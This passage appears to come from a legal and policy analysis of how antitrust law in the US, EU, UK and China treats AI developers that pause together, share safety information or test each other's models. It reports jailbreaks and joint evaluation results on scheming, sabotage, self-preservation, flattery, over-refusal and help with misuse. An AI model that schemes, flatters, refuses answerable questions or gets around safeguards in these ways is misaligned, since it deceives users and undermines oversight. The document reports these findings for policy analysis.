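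But the hockey rule excluded one player, and the teams played as many games as before. A pause among the leading developers could hold back every new frontier model, so a court could not call its effect minimal. Hockey teams also have to agree on who may play, as the colleges did in the football case, whereas AI developers do not need one another in that way.

A Chicago appeals court, the Seventh Circuit, came closest to accepting a true safety defense in *Wilk v. American Medical Association*. The association had treated it as unethical for doctors to work with chiropractors. In 1983 the court said that the defendants could justify this out of concern for scientific patient care if they proved four things:

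1. They genuinely held the concern.
2. The concern was objectively reasonable.
3. It was their dominant motive.
4. Nothing less restrictive of competition would have been adequate.

At a second trial the association failed on the second and fourth points, and the appeals court upheld an injunction against it in 1990. AI developers might do better on the second point if outside evaluators had confirmed a dangerous result. The fourth would be difficult, because they would have to explain why warning each company and letting it decide for itself would not have been enough. The court had also designed the defense around a doctor's duty to patients, three years before the dentists lost in the Supreme Court, and a judge in California does not have to accept that defense.

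### Unsafe products and agreed delays

These precedents are much more favorable to a rule against selling unsafe products than to an agreement not to develop more advanced models for a time. If developers agree not to release any model that fails a biological weapons test, each can comply by fixing its own model. They can also argue that the rule benefits customers, because few customers could check for the defect themselves.

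A six-month moratorium also delays models that are safe or could be made safe in a week. Blackmun's criticism of the engineers applies directly, since their ban covered simple jobs and sophisticated clients as well as the cases that worried them.

Developers might argue that a pause changes only the timing of competition, because everyone will compete again when it ends. The engineers made this argument too, pointing out that clients could bargain over the fee once they had chosen an engineer. The Court answered that bargaining with one seller is no substitute for competition among several, and that in any case the test is the effect on competition. Customers could choose among all the developers after an AI pause, so the first answer does not fit, but the second does because frontier developers compete largely on being first.

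Some proposals are hard to classify as either product safety standards or pauses. A ban on training models above a certain size until someone finds a reliable way to control them is a pause without an end date, though it sounds like a safety standard, because no developer can comply by improving its own product. The capability limits that Altman and Brockman proposed would resemble a product safety standard if a developer could pass a limit as soon as its own safeguards were adequate, but would be a pause if it had to wait for its rivals to agree.

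### What a general counsel could advise

Felstead warns of years of litigation and follow-on class actions, which a company's chief lawyer has to consider even if the company would eventually win. A federal decision not to sue would not rule these out. On current law, a careful lawyer would tell the board not to join a pause in reliance on a safety defense, however alarming the evidence, but the same evidence is a good reason for the company to stop on its own.

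If the board wants to act with rivals, the lawyer could suggest a shared test for a specific danger, with published results and a clear way for a developer to fix a model that fails. The company should ask customers beforehand whether the test would help them choose, and keep their answers, because the justification must rest on what customers gain. Lawyers should read the working group's documents before anyone circulates them, because a memo with a line like "take the pressure off everyone's schedule" would undermine the whole justification.

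A large customer, such as a federal agency, could help by buying only models that outside experts have tested for 60 days. Each developer could then decide for itself whether to meet that condition. Developers can also jointly ask Congress for a mandatory pause, as long as they do not discuss their own release plans or jointly stop work while they wait.

An industry group that loses an antitrust case can also lose the right to publish certain opinions. After the National Society of Professional Engineers lost a case over its ban on competitive bidding, an injunction barred it from publishing any official opinion that competitive bidding was unethical. The Supreme Court upheld the injunction over the society's free speech objection, although Chief Justice Warren Burger dissented on that point. If an AI industry group lost a case over a coordinated pause, a judge could forbid it to recommend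 another one.

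## Can developers share safety tests and research lawfully?

Developers can share much of their safety work without agreeing to delay or withhold products. Suppose company A finds a jailbreak, a request worded to bypass a model's safeguards, and warns company B that the same wording probably works on B's model. B fixes the flaw and releases its next model on schedule. Customers have as many products to choose from as before, and one of them is safer.

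A court would judge an agreement to exchange such warnings under the rule of reason. In *United States v. U.S. Gypsum* (1978), a case about plasterboard makers, the Supreme Court declined to treat even exchanges of price information as automatically illegal, because they sometimes make a market more competitive. It told courts to consider the structure of the industry and the nature of the information. The first factor counts against frontier developers, because there are so few of them that each can easily adjust to what it learns about the others. They have more control over the second, since they choose what to tell one another.

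### How sharing can help rivals collude

Jenner & Block's *Information Exchanges* (2024), a law firm's guide, describes two ways exchanging information with rivals can create liability. Frequent exchanges of private figures on prices or output can be evidence that rivals secretly agreed to fix them. The exchange can also harm competition by itself, even if the rivals never agreed on anything else.

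In *American Column & Lumber v. United States* (1921), several hundred hardwood producers reported their sales, stocks and prices to their trade association, which circulated the information among them. The association also asked members how much they expected to produce over the next two months, and its statistician warned them against overproduction. The Supreme Court found an illegal combination even though the members had not expressly promised to cut output. Four years later, in *Maple Flooring v. United States*, the Court allowed flooring manufacturers to circulate average costs and past sales figures, which they also made public.

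AI developers could get the same result as the hardwood producers by sharing their schedules. Suppose B can release its next model in April instead of July if it spends an extra $50 million. B thinks there is a 60% chance that A will release a competing model in May, in which case a July release would cost B $200 million in lost sales. The expected loss from waiting is 0.6 × $200 million, or $120 million, so B would spend the $50 million to release in April. But if A first shows B a schedule with a September release date, B can save the money and wait until July. Neither company has promised anything, but customers get B's model three months later than they otherwise would have.

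People who worry about a race would welcome this outcome, because B no longer has a reason to cut its testing short, but antitrust law treats the delay as the harm.

### What makes information sensitive

*Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), by the technology policy think tank ITIF, identifies three qualities that make information sensitive: it is strategic (a rival could use it to decide how to compete), it is current, and it is about a particular company. A developer's planned release date has all three, but a description of how researchers measure deception in language models has none.

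A federal appeals court used similar criteria in *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), in which an employee accused oil companies of holding down pay by exchanging salary data. The court was most concerned about data that was recent and detailed, that employees could not see, and that the companies met to discuss. It allowed the case to proceed even though the employee did not allege that the companies had agreed on what to pay.

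Until 2023, the federal agencies had a policy that told companies how to exchange price or wage data with fairly low antitrust risk. A third party had to collect the data, which had to be more than three months old. At least five companies had to contribute to each statistic, none could account for more than 25% of it, and the results could not allow anyone to work out a single company's figures. ITIF wants the agencies to restore this policy as a starting point and add further protection for data that is aggregated, anonymous or old.

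These conditions suit hospitals better than frontier developers. If three developers report how long they tested their last model and the average is 30 days, a developer that tested for 20 knows that the other two took a total of 70. If only two take part, each can calculate the other's figure exactly. Information that is three months old may also still be current in AI, because a training plan written three months ago may describe a model that is still months from release. A better rule would be to share a plan only after the company has carried it out or announced it.

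The Justice Department no longer accepts that such precautions guarantee that an exchange is lawful. In litigation over pork prices in October 2024, it argued that sharing information can violate the law without any agreement on prices, even when the data is aggregated, according to Morgan Lewis' *DOJ Statement of Interest States Information Sharing Among Competitors Warrants Closer Scrutiny* (2024). Linklaters' *Eerie exchanges* warns that the intermediaries may also face liability. K&L Gates' *DOJ Speaks Again* (2024) notes that the department had sued two intermediaries: Agri Stats, which circulated data among meat processors, and RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords.

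An independent intermediary can reduce the antitrust risk by removing names and dates and passing on only what engineers need to fix a problem. Lawyers can approve the agenda, stop a conversation that drifts toward release dates, and keep a record of what people discussed. A company can also limit the information to safety staff who have no say in pricing or release decisions.

### Which safety work is riskiest?

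The same criteria put the main forms of safety cooperation in a rough order, from lowest risk to highest.

| What developers share | Example | What a rival could learn | Useful precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published evaluation methods | A publishes the procedure it uses to test whether a model deceives its users | Nothing that the public does not also learn | Publish to everyone at the same time |
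| Incidents and vulnerabilities | A warns B about a jailbreak that probably works on both companies' models | Weaknesses in A's product, and perhaps who its customers are | Leave out customers, costs and the effect on A's schedule |
| Results on released models | A tests a model that B already sells and sends B the results | Little that a paying customer could not find out | Publish the results, and let each company decide how to respond |
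| Access to unreleased models | B tests A's next model for help with biological weapons | How good A's next product is and roughly when it will be ready | Use an outside tester, or keep B's testers away from its product staff |
| Release dates and training plans | A tells B that its next training run will end in May | How much time B has before it must compete | Do not share them |

The antitrust risk depends less on the form of the safety work than on what other information is shared along with it. An incident report may be harmless unless it also reveals that the fix will delay the next model by six weeks. A developer that lends a smaller company computing power for safety tests may learn from the usage records what that company is training.

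Joint research can also lead developers to divide up work. If one studies biological risks and another studies cyberattacks, they avoid paying twice for the same research and can share the results. But Felstead warns that this kind of specialization can turn into illegal market allocation, for example if one developer takes business customers and the other takes consumers.

### What the Frontier Model Forum's members share

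The Frontier Model Forum runs the main channel for sharing safety information among competing developers. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities in models, threats such as attempts to steal or manipulate them, and "capabilities of concern", such as the ability to help build biological weapons. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a year of work with the companies' experts and lawyers to define the agreement's scope and set up legal protections.

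The agreement also restricts what members may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including detecting threats, evaluating models and preparing for incidents. Most descriptions include an explicit limit, such as "for safety and security purposes only".

Limits on how companies use shared information are hard to follow. If OpenAI tells Google that an unreleased model can find and exploit software flaws without help, Google's safety staff can prepare for that danger. But they also learn how advanced a competitor's next product is, and they will still know this when a colleague asks whether Google should release its own model sooner. Capabilities of concern are therefore the most sensitive of the agreement's categories. The risk is much smaller if a member reports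 only the type of danger and how to test for it, without saying which model has the capability or when it will be released.

By February 2026, Frontier Model Forum members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. It reported that the exchange had made members' models safer, but gave no figures that would let outsiders judge by how much.

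The Forum has been more hesitant about distillation, the copying of models through their outputs, even though three members share information to detect it. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes testimony by Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it.

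Antitrust law gives companies a reason to treat detection and countermeasures differently. A shared list of suspicious accounts or network addresses helps each company protect its own service, but if the companies agree to reject the same customers, they risk a claim that they have organized a boycott. If they agree to limit access to their new models to prevent copying, they are restricting output. The companies could reduce the boycott risk by sharing the evidence and letting each one decide whether to close an account.

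### How OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models using their own internal safety tests. *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's public programming interface. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests. They published their findings at the same time.

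OpenAI compared the Claude models with four of its own on four kinds of test:

- In tests of whether a model keeps to a developer's instructions when a user tries to override them, the Claude models did very well. Both Claude models and OpenAI's o3 got a perfect score on one test that involved protecting a secret password.
- The Claude models resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini, although part of the gap in one test came from errors by the automatic grader.
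- When asked factual questions without being able to look anything up, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of them. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined less often but gave more false answers.
- In tests for scheming, where a model might deceive people in pursuit of a goal, o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates. Opus 4 did worse when it reasoned before answering.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for sabotage, self-preservation, flattery of users and willingness to help with misuse. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), no model appeared seriously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 was the most robust, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs.

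OpenAI cautioned against precise comparisons because each company knew its own models better and had designed its tests around them. OpenAI also made its tests deliberately difficult, so the results do not show how often the models misbehave in ordinary use. The exercise was still useful to OpenAI because Anthropic tested scenarios, such as whistleblowing, that went beyond OpenAI's usual tests.

The design gave an antitrust plaintiff little to challenge. The models were already on sale, the results were public, and neither company had to delay or withdraw anything if a test went badly. Customers also gained a comparison that neither company could credibly have produced alone. The testers had access to models with relaxed safeguards, which ordinary customers did not, but that access did not reveal a future product.

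The design also made the findings less useful. OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 when it published the findings, so they covered its previous generation of models. Felstead's March 2026 article suggests that the companies may have limited the tests to released models because they feared regulatory scrutiny. That is a guess, and the companies would have had other good reasons to keep unreleased models from a competitor, such as protecting trade secrets.

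Developers could get some of the benefit of testing before release without exchanging models. Anthropic could send OpenAI a test, and OpenAI could run it privately on its next model and fix what it finds. Anthropic would learn nothing about the model, but it would have to trust OpenAI to run the test properly. If it doesn't, an outside evaluator could run the tests and report only the dangers another company needs to know about.

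### The security alliances of 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic gave more than 40 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release publicly because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Participants in this alliance, Project Glasswing, included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and JPMorganChase. They could use the model only to find and fix vulnerabilities, and they were to share what they learned with one another.

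In an article for ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication on competition policy, Madhavi Singh warns that the alliance could violate Section 1. One concern is that dozens of powerful companies are exchanging technical information in private. Another is exclusion. Google can use Mythos to secure its browser before rival browser makers have access, and the security company CrowdStrike gets an advantage over smaller competitors. If the members had jointly decided to keep others out, a court might treat the alliance as a boycott, which can be illegal per se.

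The information exchange is defensible if members share only flaws and fixes. The exclusion claim depends on who chose the participants. A company can normally decide by itself whom to supply, so Anthropic's choice of partners for its own model is much less suspect than a vote by Google and Apple on whether to admit a competitor. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Supreme Court held that even a joint decision to exclude someone is illegal per se only if the group has market power or exclusive access to something that competitors need. Access to Mythos might have met the second condition as long as no other model could do the same work.

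Singh proposes that the alliance ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. The review could examine how long the exclusive access should last and how to stop members from using the model to improve their commercial products. The existing restriction to defensive use addresses such commercial use, but outsiders have no way to check whether members follow it.

OpenAI has a similar program, Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives vetted security specialists access to advanced capabilities. Each company runs its own program, so neither has agreed to restrict its output. The legal position would change if OpenAI and Anthropic promised each other to limit their next models to these groups until a certain date. Just Security's article argues that there is a good security reason for such a promise, because a foreign company that wants to copy a new capability needs access to only one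 of the models that have it, but acknowledges that a court could treat the coordination as an output restraint.

### Shared safety standards

PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reported that Anthropic hoped testing models with OpenAI would help establish good practice for such evaluations. If several developers adopt the same practice, they begin to set a standard. Setting standards is usually lawful under the rule of reason, and the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, has asked the federal agencies to say so explicitly about AI safety testing. But companies have used safety standards to hurt competitors.

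*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) involved a small company, Hydrolevel, that had developed a device to shut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive of the dominant manufacturer, McDonnell & Miller, sat on the committee that interpreted the society's boiler safety code. He helped write a letter asking the society about such devices, and the committee's chairman, who had also worked on the letter, prepared the society's reply. The reply implied that Hydrolevel's device was unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's sales staff showed it to customers. The Supreme Court held the society liable because its officials had appeared to speak with its authority, even though the society had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it.

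In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), a fire safety association was considering whether to allow plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires in walls, in its model electrical code. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by four votes. The companies had broken none of the association's rules, but a jury found that they had violated antitrust law, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict. Although many governments adopted the code as law, the association was a private body, so the companies could not claim the protection that the law gives to lobbying.

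An AI standards group could fail in similar ways. If engineers from the leading developers decide whether a rival's method of controlling its models counts as safe, they have an interest in saying no. The group should let smaller developers and independent experts vote, publish its technical reasons, and offer an appeal to people who do not work for a competitor. Members should take no part in decisions about their own products or those of their closest rivals. The Forum's narrow membership matters more for setting standards than for exchanging jailbreaks, because SpaceXAI and smaller developers would be held to a standard they had no part in writing.

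Enforcing a shared safety test adds a separate risk. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a heater manufacturer alleged that an industry association had arbitrarily refused its seal of approval, and that gas companies then refused to supply gas for its heaters. The Supreme Court held that these allegations were enough to state a violation. AI developers may publish a test and tell customers who passed it, but they would run a much greater risk if they agreed with the big cloud companies to deny computing power to anyone who hadn't passed.

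### Does the law prevent sharing, or does uncertainty?

The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, argued in 2024 that without guidance or a safe harbor, cautious company lawyers were "unlikely to allow any significant cooperation or communication between rank and file employees". Just Security's article, which quotes this analysis, adds that legal review can take so long that busy researchers do not bother to request it. Its authors have a stake in the issue, since they drafted a legislative proposal on AI security cooperation and support a bill based on similar ideas.

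Felstead also blames uncertainty in the March article, since the cost and embarrassment of a lawsuit can deter companies from sharing even if they would win. Financier Worldwide's *Antitrust and information exchange* notes that defendants in antitrust cases often have to hand over emails and text messages from dozens of executives.

A small chance of such a case can stop a useful exchange. Suppose that warning a rival about a jailbreak is worth $100,000 to a developer, mostly because the rival may return the favor. The developer's lawyer sees a 1 in 200 chance that the warning will lead to a lawsuit that would cost $40 million to win. The expected cost is $200,000, so the lawyer advises against sending the warning. If clearer rules reduced the chance to 1 in 2,000, the expected cost would be $20,000 and the lawyer would approve. The developer's calculation leaves out the warning's value to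 the public, which might be millions of dollars.

The Institute's prediction has proved partly right. Since 2024, six large companies have shared vulnerabilities and two have tested each other's models, so legal uncertainty has not prevented all cooperation. But the Forum's members needed a year of legal preparation before they signed an agreement. The channel they created is formal and narrow in scope, unlike a phone call between researchers at Google and Anthropic about a problem they had both just discovered.

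For warnings about vulnerabilities and tests of released models, the main legal obstacle is therefore uncertainty. Meserole told a House subcommittee in June that effective sharing depends on clear guidance about what companies may exchange under antitrust and export control law (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). For unreleased models, guidance would help with the safeguards, but some legal risk would remain because the tests can reveal a competitor's next product. Clearer guidance would do little for developers that want to exchange release dates or training plans, because they already have good reason to expect a court to object.

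## What does competition law outside the United States allow?

Even if Congress exempted a six-month pause from American antitrust law, the developers would still have to obey competition law everywhere else the pause affected customers. Hua and Belfield's *AI & Antitrust* (2021) is the most detailed study of how European law would treat cooperation among AI developers.

The European Commission, which enforces the EU's competition rules, can act against foreign companies whose agreement has immediate, substantial and foreseeable effects in the EU. If two Californian developers agreed in San Francisco to delay a model they sell in Paris, their agreement would probably meet that test. The maximum fine is 10% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, so a developer with revenue of $50 billion could be fined up to $5 billion even if little of that revenue came from Europe. The Commission can also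 order the companies to end the agreement and impose daily penalties if they refuse. Customers can sue for their losses in national courts.

### What Article 101 forbids

Article 101(1) of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* bans agreements between companies whose "object or effect" is to restrict competition. Unlike Section 1 of the Sherman Act, it gives examples, including agreements to "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". An agreement to pause training limits technical development, and an agreement to delay a release limits what reaches the market.

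If an agreement restricts competition by object, the Commission does not have to prove that it had any harmful effect. This resembles the American per se rule, but companies can still try to justify the agreement under Article 101(3), which exempts agreements that meet four conditions. Hua and Belfield consider such a defense difficult but theoretically possible.

Article 101 also covers "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation, even without a binding agreement. Hua and Belfield warn that this can include public announcements. They cite the Commission's investigation of container shipping lines that had announced price increases in advance. Its preliminary view was that the announcements let the lines signal their plans to one another. The case ended in 2016 without a final finding because the lines promised to change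 how they announced prices.

Hua and Belfield apply the same reasoning to OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project close to AGI. The promise falls outside Article 101 if OpenAI made it alone, but could become part of a common understanding if competitors published matching promises. They advise developers not to persuade rivals to make the same promise. Amodei's September essay did call on rivals to coordinate, but too vaguely to reveal much about Anthropic's plans.

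### The car makers that agreed not to compete on clean exhaust

The closest European precedent concerns diesel cars. Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which can be removed by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust. Using more AdBlue generally makes the exhaust cleaner but requires a bigger tank or more frequent refills. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, held frequent technical meetings about this technology between June 2009 and October 2014, according to JURIST's *European Commission imposes €875 million fine on BMW, Volkswagen* (2021).

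The companies agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills, and they shared estimates of how much AdBlue their cars would use. Each therefore knew that its rivals did not plan to clean exhaust much better than the law required. In July 2021 the Commission imposed fines of €875,189,000, according to its press release, reprinted in CleanTechnica's *European Commission Fines Car Manufacturers €875 Million For Antitrust Violations*. Volkswagen's share was about €502 million and BMW's about €373 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory*.

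The Commission reasoned that the companies had the technology to do better than the legal minimum but had agreed not to compete on doing so, and it treated this agreement as a restriction by object. McHugh and Cassert point out in *EU fines German car makers $1 billion over emission collusion* that the case was separate from Volkswagen's emissions cheating scandal, which involved cars that used a different technology.

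This was the Commission's first cartel decision based only on a limit to technical development, with no price fixing or division of customers. Because the theory was new, the Commission cut every company's fine by 20% (see also Kramer Levin's *Car emissions case*). AI developers could not count on the same reduction. But the car makers had admitted their part and settled, so no court tested the Commission's reasoning on appeal.

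The case is closely relevant to AI because the car makers' engineers were discussing technology, much of it for legitimate reasons. The Commission told the companies that they could standardize the AdBlue filler neck, discuss quality standards for the fluid and develop dosing software together. Ashurst's *The car emission cleaning cartel* concludes that competitors may cooperate on environmental goals, but not as cover for a cartel. AI developers that share a test for dangerous capabilities are doing something similar to standardizing the filler neck, but agreeing on how capable their next models will be would be closer to the car makers' illegal agreement on tank sizes.

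An agreement among developers not to test their models more thoroughly than the EU's AI Act requires would be almost the same offense. A pause differs from both this case and the American smog case of 1969 because the developers would be holding back a risky product rather than a cleaner one. European law gives them more grounds than American law to argue that this difference matters.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101* (2023) include a chapter on sustainability agreements between competitors. If the companies can show that sustainability is the agreement's main aim, and this casts reasonable doubt on whether it restricts competition by object, the Commission has to examine the agreement's effects. This does not apply if the companies use the aim to disguise a limit on output or innovation. Developers that agreed to pause while one of them had a comfortable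 lead would probably be accused of doing so.

Daimler's immunity also suggests that a developer could join a secret private pause, report it, and leave its rivals to pay the fines. The Commission offers immunity to the first member that reveals a secret cartel. Publishing the agreement would remove most of the incentive to report it, but would also make it easy to prove.

### The four conditions for an exemption

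Suppose four developers agree to hold back their next models for six months because early tests suggest the models could help a novice make a biological weapon. To rely on Article 101(3), they would have to prove that the pause meets all four of the provision's conditions.

The pause must first improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress. The Commission reads this broadly enough to include less polluting products, and Hua and Belfield think that a safer, more rigorously tested AI system could qualify. But the benefit must be objective, concrete and verifiable. A company that claims to reduce water pollution, for example, must explain how and estimate by how much. Developers could more easily show that six months of testing would fix a known fault than show that a slower race would make everyone more careful. Hua and Belfield note that competition authorities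 usually assume that a race produces better products. Hua and Belfield suggest relying on ordinary savings, such as lower research costs, where possible, but a pause alone offers few of these.

The companies would also have to show that every restriction is indispensable, meaning that no practical and less restrictive measure, such as stronger auditing, would achieve the same benefit. In its guidelines, the Commission generally expects each company to pursue sustainability on its own, but recognizes a "first mover disadvantage". In its example, one company pays to create demand for a greener product and its rivals profit without paying. A developer that pauses alone faces a similar problem.

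The AI Act weakens that argument because it already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Under the guidelines, companies cannot claim that they need a restrictive agreement merely to meet obligations the law places on each of them. They would have to show that the pause makes models substantially safer than the act requires or addresses a danger the act does not cover. A pause that continued after the fault had been fixed would fail this condition in any case.

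Consumers must receive a fair share of the benefit, which the Commission takes to mean that customers in the affected market must be no worse off overall. Suppose a pause costs European AI customers €2 billion. It also lowers by one percentage point the probability of an accident that would cost the EU €1 trillion, an expected benefit of €10 billion. If AI customers bear 30% of the risk, their share of the benefit is €3 billion and the pause passes. If they bear 10%, their share is €1 billion and it fails, even though the benefit to Europeans as a whole is five times the cost.

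This condition becomes easier to meet as more people use AI, because the customers increasingly are the public. AI customers may also be victims of the same catastrophe as everyone else. Under the guidelines, the benefit of cleaner air can count in full when everyone uses cleaner fuel, because the drivers who buy the fuel breathe that air. If people buy clothes made from sustainable cotton grown far away, the growers' cleaner land counts only as far as the buyers would pay for it.

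In 2013 the Dutch competition authority examined a plan by electricity producers to close five old coal plants together. It estimated that higher prices would cost customers about €75 million a year, while cleaner air would be worth about €30 million, and concluded that the plan would probably not qualify for an exemption. The authority gave no credit for lower carbon emissions because other companies could use the emission permits that the closed plants no longer needed. A pause in AI development has the same weakness if customers, chips and researchers move to a developer that has not joined.

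Finally, the agreement must not let the companies eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products in question. Hua and Belfield call this a catch-22, because an agreement that all the strong competitors join is more likely to slow the race but also more likely to fail this condition. They recommend leaving enough competition to satisfy the law while reducing the pressure to race.

The 2023 guidelines, written after Hua and Belfield's article, make the problem less severe for a short pause. An agreement can cover a whole industry if the companies still compete vigorously on at least one important matter, such as price. The companies can also stop competing for a limited time if this does not affect how competition develops afterward. The four developers could argue that they would keep competing to sell their existing models and would compete fully again in six months. But the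 pause would affect later competition if it preserved the leader's advantage or let the companies align their plans for the following year.

Hua and Belfield advise companies to cooperate early, because cooperation reduces competition more when a rival is close to having its own product. But developers may discover the most convincing evidence of danger only when a model is almost finished, which is too late to follow this advice.

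### What the EU accepts more easily

The Commission's guidelines are more favorable to common standards. They describe a "soft safe harbor" for sustainability standards, which the Commission considers unlikely to harm competition if they meet six conditions:

1. The process is transparent, and any interested competitor can take part.
2. Companies that do not want to adopt the standard do not have to.
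3. Participants remain free to set themselves a higher standard.
4. They exchange no more sensitive information than the standard requires.
5. Everyone has fair access to the result, including companies that join later.
6. Either the standard does not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, or the participants together have no more than 20% of any affected market.

A published safety test that any developer could use might satisfy all of these conditions. A pause would not, because the guidelines exclude agreements that limit participants' output, so it would need an individual assessment. The safe harbor also does not protect companies that directly pressure an outsider to withdraw a model that fails the test. The Commission treats such pressure as a restriction by object.

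The Commission thinks that competitors can sometimes lawfully agree to withdraw products. In one hypothetical example, every maker of washing machines agrees to phase out its least efficient models, which account for about 35% of sales. Buyers of those models have to pay at least €40 to €70 more for a machine, but most recover the money through lower electricity and water bills. Advertising has failed to persuade these buyers to choose more efficient machines, and the makers continue to compete on price and innovation. The Commission concludes that the agreement would probably qualify for an exemption.

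AI developers could use this example to defend a joint decision to retire old models that are easy to use for dangerous purposes. It offers less support for a pause, which would keep the newest products off the market and limit competition on innovation, whereas the washing machine makers still compete on innovation.

Companies may also agree to comply with a precise requirement in a binding international treaty that a government has not fully implemented or enforced. If states agreed by treaty to ban training runs above a certain size, developers could promise one another to respect the ban before every country had passed its own law. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI would not cover such a promise, since it contains general duties and no limit on training.

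In Europe, AI developers remain liable for an agreement that a government supports or facilitates, but not for one that public authorities compel them to make. The government mediation that Amodei requested in September would therefore give them little protection there.

### Can rules for the environment cover catastrophic risk?

The Commission's definition of sustainability includes meeting today's needs without harming future generations' ability to meet theirs. It covers social and economic development as well as the environment, and the guidelines' list of aims is explicitly incomplete. Developers could reasonably argue that preventing an AI catastrophe belongs on the list. But the Commission is cautious about what such an aim can justify. Colangelo (2024), in *The EU Commission's Guidelines on Horizontal Cooperation Agreements*, finds that the Commission largely kept its traditional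 approach. The Commission still requires that customers in the affected market receive a fair share of the benefit.

The UK applies a similar ban and similar conditions under its Competition Act. In October 2023, its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published its *Green agreements guidance* on how they apply to environmental agreements. Under this guidance, the benefits of most such agreements to people who buy the product must outweigh the harm to them. But if an agreement combats climate change, the companies may be able to count its benefits to all UK consumers. If the figures in the earlier example applied to Britain, the companies could count the whole €10 billion against the €2 billion cost, instead of only the customers' share.

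The CMA justified this approach by the "exceptional nature of the harms" from climate change (quoted in Oxera's *Green agreements*). The same reason applies at least as strongly to a catastrophe that could kill millions of people, because in both cases much of the harm falls on people outside the market and may be irreversible.

The limits on the CMA's approach are harder to apply to AI. Sarah Cardell, its chief executive, said in a speech quoted by the law firm Macfarlanes that an agreement must make a "substantial and demonstrable contribution" in line with well-established national or international goals. Climate policy has emissions targets and an accepted way of measuring emissions in tons. Governments have not agreed on a maximum level of AI risk, and researchers cannot measure how much risk a six-month pause would remove. A pause tied to one failed test of a model's weapons capabilities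 would come closer to the CMA's standard than a general slowdown would.

During the consultation, the law firm Cleary Gottlieb urged the CMA to apply its approach more widely and to count benefits worldwide, but the final guidance counts benefits to the UK population, and only for climate agreements. Cleary Gottlieb's *UK CMA publishes Green Agreements Guidance* notes that the EU guidelines cover more subjects but are less generous about whose benefits count. A pause in AI development may fit the EU's definition of sustainability but not its strict test of benefits, and the UK's easier test applies only to climate agreements.

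Other parts of the UK guidance would help if the CMA adopted them for AI. The guidance, as quoted by the law firm Travers Smith, might exempt even an agreement that ends all competition "for a limited time". Companies planning an environmental agreement can also ask the CMA for informal advice under its open-door policy. But the guidance does not bind the courts, so a customer could still sue.

The EU's highest court has recognized another way to take public interests into account. In *Wouters* (2002), it allowed the Dutch bar to forbid partnerships between lawyers and accountants, because the bar could reasonably consider the ban necessary for the proper practice of law. The ban fell outside Article 101(1), so the bar did not have to show that the ban met the four conditions. The US Supreme Court had rejected a comparable argument from the engineers. But the Dutch bar had public regulatory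 powers, which AI developers lack. In *European Superleague* (2023), the court also held that companies cannot rely on *Wouters* for agreements that restrict competition by object, and the Commission would probably classify a pause as such an agreement.

### China's exemptions

China's Anti-Monopoly Law, last amended in 2022, bars competitors from agreeing to limit output or restrict the development of new technology or products. A pause could violate both rules. The law also applies to agreements made abroad that restrict competition in the Chinese market.

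Article 20 exempts several kinds of agreement, including those that improve technology, set common product standards or serve public interests "such as" saving energy, protecting the environment and providing disaster relief. That wording could also cover preventing a disaster caused by AI. In these cases the companies must also prove that the agreement will not seriously restrict competition and that consumers will share the benefits, so a pause among all the leading developers would struggle to qualify.

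A separate exemption protects legitimate interests in foreign trade and economic cooperation and does not require that proof. Another covers any situation specified by law or by the State Council, China's cabinet. The government could therefore authorize a pause without asking a court to accept a new theory of consumer benefit. It could also order Chinese developers to stop, and then they would not need an agreement.

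Companies that carry out an illegal agreement risk a fine of 1% to 10% of their sales in the previous year. If they never carry it out, the maximum is 3 million yuan, or roughly $400,000.

### The four systems compared

| Jurisdiction | Likely starting point for an agreed pause | Can safety justify it? | Whose benefits count? | Maximum public fine for a company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Illegal per se if a court sees a bare output restriction | Only if it also benefits competition | Mainly customers in the affected market | $100 million, or twice the gain or loss if that is more |
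| European Union | A restriction by object, though a genuine sustainability aim may lead to a review of its effects | Yes, if the companies prove all four conditions | Customers in the affected market, including their share of wider benefits | 10% of worldwide annual revenue |
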